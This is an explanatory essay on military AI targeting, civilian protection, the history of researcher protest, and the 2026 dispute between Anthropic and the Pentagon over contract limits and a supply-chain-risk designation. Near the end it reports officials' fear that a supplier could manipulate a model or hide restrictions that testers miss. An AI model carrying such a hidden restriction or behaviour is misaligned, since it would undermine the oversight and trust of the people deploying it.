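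The Army has so far described its progress mainly by how many systems it has connected. In its Ivy Sting exercises, it went from one networked firing system paired with one command node to three systems paired with six nodes. Pfaff counts this as an improvement but warns that every such step adds complexity and makes it harder to know when to trust the result. Pfaff's three measures would be useful in these exercises because commanders could find out whether a larger network had helped anyone notice a mistake.

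### Civilian protection before and after Minab

While the Pentagon expanded its use of AI, it dismissed many of the people whose job was to limit harm to civilians. Direct Message News' *Pentagon cut its civilian-harm unit* (2026) reports that staff fell from nearly 200 to about two dozen. Senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme, and the backlash may lead to its partial restoration, according to Rose and Allam's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Allam and Rose's *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, an effort it had helped to found.

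Software has replaced some of this work. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. An assistant could help a small team read more reports, but without a database of past harm, errors by the team or the assistant are harder to detect.

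One military argument for the cuts is that a targeting system built for counterinsurgency is unlikely to be useful in a war with China, which would be very different in pace and scale. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, makes this argument in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* He is right that nobody could spend days on each target in such a war, but planners can check a building years before a war starts, as they could have done with the school in Minab. Forces that expect to have no time for checking during a war need more people to do it in peacetime.

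Central Command changed its procedures after Minab. The fullest available account is The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. The command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The system now checks for inconsistent intelligence and can help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and reviews planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. The United States has still not formally accepted responsibility, although Admiral Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

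These changes address the right fault. They are also an example of military AI built to protect civilians, which Just Security had complained was missing. But Maven cannot correct the official database, so the same error could mislead the next user unless a person fixes the entry. And before Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed alerts that the intelligence was old.

Whether the new checks reduce errors will depend on whether reviewers keep looking for mistakes themselves. If 50 of 1,000 planned targets are out of date and reviewers catch half, 25 mistakes remain. Software that caught 80 percent would leave ten by itself, or about five if the reviewers kept working independently. Software that caught only 30 percent would leave 35 if the reviewers relied on it and stopped looking. Central Command has not published the real figures, but it could estimate them by planting known errors in a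 practice list.

### Britain and China

The British and Chinese governments make promises about human control that sound similar to the American ones, but their publicly known spending and practice differ more.

| | Declared | Funded or ordered | Known practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Humans make lethal decisions | An Autonomous Warfare Command | Used Maven in a campaign against 13,000 targets |
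| Britain | Human involvement suited to the context | More than £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web | Has tested AI-assisted targeting in exercises |
| China | Weapons should stay under human control | No published budget for military AI | Bought Harpy, which attacks radars by itself |

Britain announced its Digital Targeting Web in the Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 and aimed to have it by 2027. The network is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services, so that an aircraft, a drone or a cyber unit could attack a target that a ship had found. Ministers justified it by citing the war in Ukraine and the advantage of faster decisions. The plan rests on the third and fifth assumptions, with almost no argument for either.

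Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This promise, like the American directive, applies to weapons, whereas the web will mostly pass information and proposals to people. A British officer who approves a target after a few seconds would satisfy the wording, because the policy sets no minimum for time or evidence.

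China's official papers call for more restraint than American ones do. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the government urged states to keep weapons under human control and opposed using AI to seek absolute military advantage. In 2018, it told the CCW talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them.

That support commits China to much less than it seems to, because the definition China offered in 2018 is narrow. It described the weapons of concern as lethal, free of human control throughout the mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to count, hardly any military would want one, since it could not be called off and would attack anything. Harpy would remain legal because it attacks only radars.

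By contrast, China's government said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon. James Mulvenon, an American intelligence consultant, told a Senate committee that the Chinese armed forces want to move beyond "informatized" warfare, which is built around networks (Mulvenon, 2025). His testimony is useful but second-hand, and the hearing was about China's challenge to American leadership in AI. Public evidence of what Chinese units actually do with AI is much poorer than for the United States, where reporters, members of Congress and former officials regularly reveal things the Pentagon would have kept quiet.

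In February 2026 both the United States and China declined to join about 35 other states in a non-binding declaration on military AI. The two countries had already agreed on one limit in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's draft bill would make it illegal for the American military to leave that decision to AI. Neither country can inspect the other's software, so the agreement is no easier to verify than one on targeting would be. It was possible because a false alarm could destroy both countries, so neither would gain much by being first to remove human control.

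## How computing researchers and technology workers have responded

Defence ministries rely on researchers and companies to build their AI, and some researchers and technology workers have objected to this work since the 1980s. Others have defended it, or have taken part while refusing particular uses. The early critics mostly argued that military AI could not be trusted to work, while many later critics have worried about the consequences if it did work.

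### Strategic Computing and its critics

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) was a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on "machine intelligence". The agency chose three applications to guide the research: an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle management system for an aircraft carrier group. According to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, DARPA intended these applications to appeal to the Army, the Air Force and the Navy.

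DARPA's main argument was that ordinary computers handle unexpected situations badly. Its example was an automatic tracking radar used in a recent war. Four enemy aircraft came over the horizon together and then split up in four directions, and the radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost them all. The solution was simple, but it took several days because programmers had to write and test it at home and then fly it out to the radars. DARPA wanted computers that could adapt in the field.

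DARPA expected defence against nuclear missiles to be the hardest case. Commanders would have so little time that they would probably have to rely almost completely on automation, although the agency acknowledged that the decisions would also be very complex and unpredictable.

This worried a group of researchers at Xerox, including Suchman, who was then working on her photocopier study. As she told Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, she and the engineer Severo Ornstein helped organise Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which at first concentrated on the dangers of automating the command of nuclear weapons. In 1984 Ornstein, Suchman and the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith published CPSR's assessment of DARPA's plan.

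They agreed with DARPA that unanticipated situations were the central problem, but they did not think AI would solve it. Their argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Designers can prepare a program only for the kinds of situation they have thought of.
2. The leading AI technique of the time, the expert system, applied rules collected from human specialists. More rules would cover more cases, but only cases that the specialists had foreseen.
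3. When rules fail, people fall back on common sense, and nobody knew how to give a computer that.
4. Nobody can rehearse a nuclear war, so the first realistic test of the system would be the war itself.

They concluded that nobody should rely on such systems for decisions that could have devastating consequences. DARPA's own radar story supports this conclusion because it shows an opponent looking for situations that designers missed. The enemy pilots had the same radar and had worked out what would confuse it.

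Borning (1987) describes a false alarm on the night of 3 June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused a display at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska to indicate that submarines had launched missiles. Officers could check the warning against independent evidence from radars and satellites, which had detected nothing. The people who approved the Minab strike lacked such evidence.

### Parnas and Smith on missile defence

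President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against Soviet missiles, a few months before DARPA published its own plan. In June 1985 David Parnas resigned from the Pentagon panel that advised on computing for the shield, because he believed that nobody would ever have good reason to trust the shield's software. He had worked on military software for years, including programs for a Navy attack aircraft, and did not object to defence work in general.

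An engineer who tests a bridge with a 10-tonne lorry and a 20-tonne lorry can be fairly confident about a 15-tonne one. Testing software doesn't give the same assurance, because a small change in the input can send a program down an untested path. Programmers usually deal with this by releasing a program, watching it fail and correcting it. The shield would have to work the first time, against decoys its designers had never seen, in a battle too short for anyone to correct a mistake.

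In December the rest of the panel reported that the software was feasible if designers built the shield from loosely connected parts that could each operate independently, rather than around a single central program. This design protects well against one failure disabling everything, but it helps less if every part relies on the same mistaken assumption about what an enemy missile looks like.

Smith explained in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that mathematicians can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification fits the world. More powerful methods of proof don't remove this limit. In October 1960, an American warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar detected the moon rising. The equipment could have met its specification and still made this mistake, because nobody had allowed for the moon. Targeting software that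 works from an outdated list has the same problem.

### Which predictions held

DARPA spent over $1 billion on its Strategic Computing program between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks. The program's autonomous vehicle was the most visible disappointment. Time reported that it mistook shadows for logs and had trouble at intersections. Its pilot's assistant worked in simulators but never became standard equipment.

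Planning software did better. In 1990 and 1991, American forces used DART, a DARPA-funded program, to schedule the movement of troops and supplies to the Gulf, and officials said the savings had repaid decades of spending on AI. This fits the critics' argument, because planners know how many ships and tanks they have, and they usually catch scheduling errors before anyone dies.

The United States never built Reagan's missile shield. That doesn't prove Parnas right, because the cost, the difficulty of building the weapons and the collapse of the Soviet Union were also good reasons to stop. The Patriot accidents of 2003 are better evidence for his argument, because the system's designers had not adequately allowed for friendly jets.

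DARPA was also right about some things, though decades early. According to the Good Science Project, one of its goals was software that could follow speech with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office, or 500 in a noisy place. Ordinary phones now do far better. The critics' point about common sense has also weakened, since language models can often respond sensibly to situations nobody listed for them. But an enemy can still search for inputs that confuse them, and peacetime tests can't reproduce a major war.

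### What later campaigns demanded

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, and three colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in 2009. They wanted governments to ban robots that kill people without a human making the decision, and to negotiate limits on other armed robots. Suchman later joined. ICRAC wanted international law to bind every country, whereas CPSR had mainly tried to influence an American programme.

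In 2015, thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Under that wording, the ban would not have covered defensive guns on ships or software that proposes targets to a person.

The letter's argument was almost the opposite of CPSR's. Its signatories feared that autonomous weapons would work well and, because building them requires no rare materials, become as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles, so that terrorists and dictators could buy them. Both arguments can be true of the same weapon. A drone that picks the wrong person one time in five is useless to an army that obeys the law of war but might still be useful to an assassin.

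Some roboticists opposed a ban. Ronald Arkin, who thinks robots could eventually protect civilians better than soldiers do, preferred a moratorium that states could lift once robots had been shown to do so. A moratorium would give researchers a reason to improve the weapons, whereas a permanent ban would prevent any benefit as well as the harm. But states would have to agree on what counts as proof, and armed forces have so far published very little of the evidence states would need to decide.

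In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive, which Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes. They asked Google to cancel Project Maven and to promise that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Suchman and two colleagues wrote a letter of support that over 1,000 scholars signed.

At first, the employees got most of what they wanted. Google let the Maven contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though it said it would continue other work with the military. In February 2025 it removed the weapons pledge, which it had written itself and could delete without anyone's permission. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff,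 with Google's Gemini as the first model.

### The premises of the 2021 commission report

By 2021, American policy treated military AI as urgent. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, published a final report of about 750 pages that called for much more investment. Suchman thought the commission had left the most basic questions out of the discussion, and listed six premises that it had not examined:

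1. National security depends on military dominance, which now depends on dominance in AI.
2. The commission was independent and had no conflicts of interest.
3. AI is a single, coherent technology.
4. The United States is in an arms race with China.
5. More investment is the answer to AI's limits and vulnerabilities.
6. Autonomous weapons are inevitable.

She objected to the second premise because many commissioners came from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, or from universities with large defence contracts. She accepted that the government might have chosen them for their expertise. They could have had both expertise and an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to check their conclusions but not to dismiss them.

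The fourth and sixth premises are close to the fifth assumption, that rivals leave no choice but to seek faster decisions. Suchman pointed out that the commission warned that AI would speed up war beyond human understanding, then recommended more AI as the response. She would rather have governments negotiate a slowdown. She shows that the commission's argument is circular, but not that a rival would agree to slow down or keep its word.

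On the third premise, she said that "AI" was largely a marketing term for data analysis, a useful correction to officials who struggled to define it. Jack Shanahan, then the head of the Pentagon's AI centre, had given Netflix and Amazon recommendations as examples, although errors in film recommendations are harmless. Her description fits today's systems less well, since language models can now carry out long tasks on their own, but the differences between systems still matter as much as she suggested.

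The fifth premise is the easiest to test, because the Pentagon publishes what it wants researchers to work on.

### How defence funding steers research

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined the calls for proposals that the Pentagon issued between 2007 and 2023. They downloaded 46,175 federal grant documents, narrowed them to 7,187 from the Pentagon, and then used search software and statistical grouping to find calls worth reading closely.

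Many researchers who would refuse to build a weapon accept military money for "basic" research, which supposedly has no particular use. Widder and colleagues found that military funding calls often tie such research to military uses. One fellowship funded ambitious "blue sky" research but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for basic research on laser sensing included aiming artillery among the things the results could help with. Another call offered money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

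Universities can also blur the distinction between weapons research and other work. Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon, classed an autonomous military vehicle called Crusher as "non-weapons" work because the university itself had not fitted weapons to it.

Widder and colleagues also describe a recurring pattern they call the "one small problem" caveat. A funding call praises the progress so far, names a remaining obstacle and offers money to overcome it. Each failure then becomes a reason for more funding, never for stopping. DARPA used similar reasoning in 1983, when it cited the radar that lost four aircraft as a reason to develop a far more ambitious kind of computer.

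This is good evidence of what the Pentagon hoped to get, but weaker evidence of what researchers did, because the study covers funding calls and not the resulting projects. Scientists may mention the battlefield in a proposal and then do the work they had always planned. Widder and colleagues also chose their examples to raise questions, not to measure how common each pattern was. Medical funders, too, describe progress and then ask for money to solve the next problem, but patients usually find out whether a treatment worked, while the Pentagon rarely publishes how its targeting software performs.

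Defence funding has also paid for much useful civilian research, and scientists who refuse the money cannot stop the military from using what they publish. Widder and colleagues argue that researchers who accept it should face up to their part in what the military does with the results, but they do not call on everyone to refuse.

### Anthropic's two refusals

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms, although the company wanted to do military work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans,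 according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each in a public statement (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He opposed mass domestic surveillance on principle, because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve it. He also supported the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine.

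Amodei's position on weapons is therefore much closer to Parnas's than to the Google employees'. If tests showed that a model was reliable enough, Anthropic would have to drop the restriction or find another reason for it.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in deploying autonomous weapons. The Pentagon maintained that the government decides which lawful uses to make of a tool it has bought. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that he had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over the department.

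There is a serious argument for the administration's position, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a company, and commanders need to know that their software will work when they need it. According to one Pentagon official, Anthropic had suggested that the department could phone for permission if it needed an exception, which would not work during a missile attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business but should not reserve control over lawful military uses.

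The argument's weakness is that "lawful" is a low standard here, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

### OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. It published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

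| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, in wording added on 2 March |
| Means of enforcement | The contract only | The contract, OpenAI's own safety software, and staff with security clearance |
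| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic cannot see into | Only in the cloud, and not on board weapons |

OpenAI argued that its terms gave better protection than Anthropic's because it could check how the Pentagon was using its models. That is an advantage, since Anthropic could neither see the Pentagon's prompts nor enforce its rules technically. A model that runs only in the cloud is also a poor choice for a drone that has lost its radio link. But it could still pick a target from a data centre and send the coordinates to a connected weapon.

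OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon forbids its AI from independently directing weapons only where some other rule already requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 does not require it. OpenAI also said that the contract would hold the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they later changed. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, concluded from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that this claim was probably wrong.

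Both companies restricted weapons that act without a person, but not decision support. Both therefore in effect relied on the fourth assumption, that a person who approves a strike controls it. American forces used Claude in the campaign against Iran while Anthropic's limits were in place, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

### In the courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in different courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, though she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. In its only written justification, a four-page memorandum, the government warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company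 could not access or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design, as quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems.

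The two courts disagreed about the government's motive, but their views of the technical risk are easier to reconcile. Anthropic can't change a model that is already installed, but it trains the next one, and the Pentagon's testers might miss a hidden restriction. The same is true of every other company that supplies a language model. In the San Francisco case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands, and said the difference was its lack of trust in Anthropic.

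On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

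### Did protest change the systems or only the suppliers?

Maven's history suggests that protest mostly changed which companies supplied the programme. Palantir replaced Google, and the programme kept growing. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its competitors were ready to replace it. Hegseth's remark about other vendors explains why one company's refusal can't stop a programme that several companies can supply, though it delays the military and perhaps leaves it with a worse product.

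Protest may have had more influence on the terms of the work. The Pentagon adopted its ethical principles for AI less than two years after the Google letter, when it badly wanted technology companies to cooperate. OpenAI added its wording on surveillance within days of Anthropic's exclusion and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every company. The timing suggests a connection in both cases but doesn't prove one. OpenAI's cloud-only deployment limits the system itself, although the company chose that limit and could presumably agree to drop it.

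The best-documented improvements to how Maven checks targets came after the strike on the school in Minab. Neither the Google employees nor Anthropic had asked for such checks. The employees wanted no part in the project, and Anthropic's restrictions concerned other uses. People who stay in a programme are better placed to ask for such changes, which is one of the best reasons for researchers to do military work. But their influence is limited if the customer can replace them as soon as they object.

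Workers might have more power if they acted across companies. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google, both rivals of Anthropic, filed a brief supporting it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If every leading company kept the same restriction, the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching suppliers. It could still adapt a model that anyone can download, or pay a defence contractor to build one, but the result might be less reliable than the models it had been refused.
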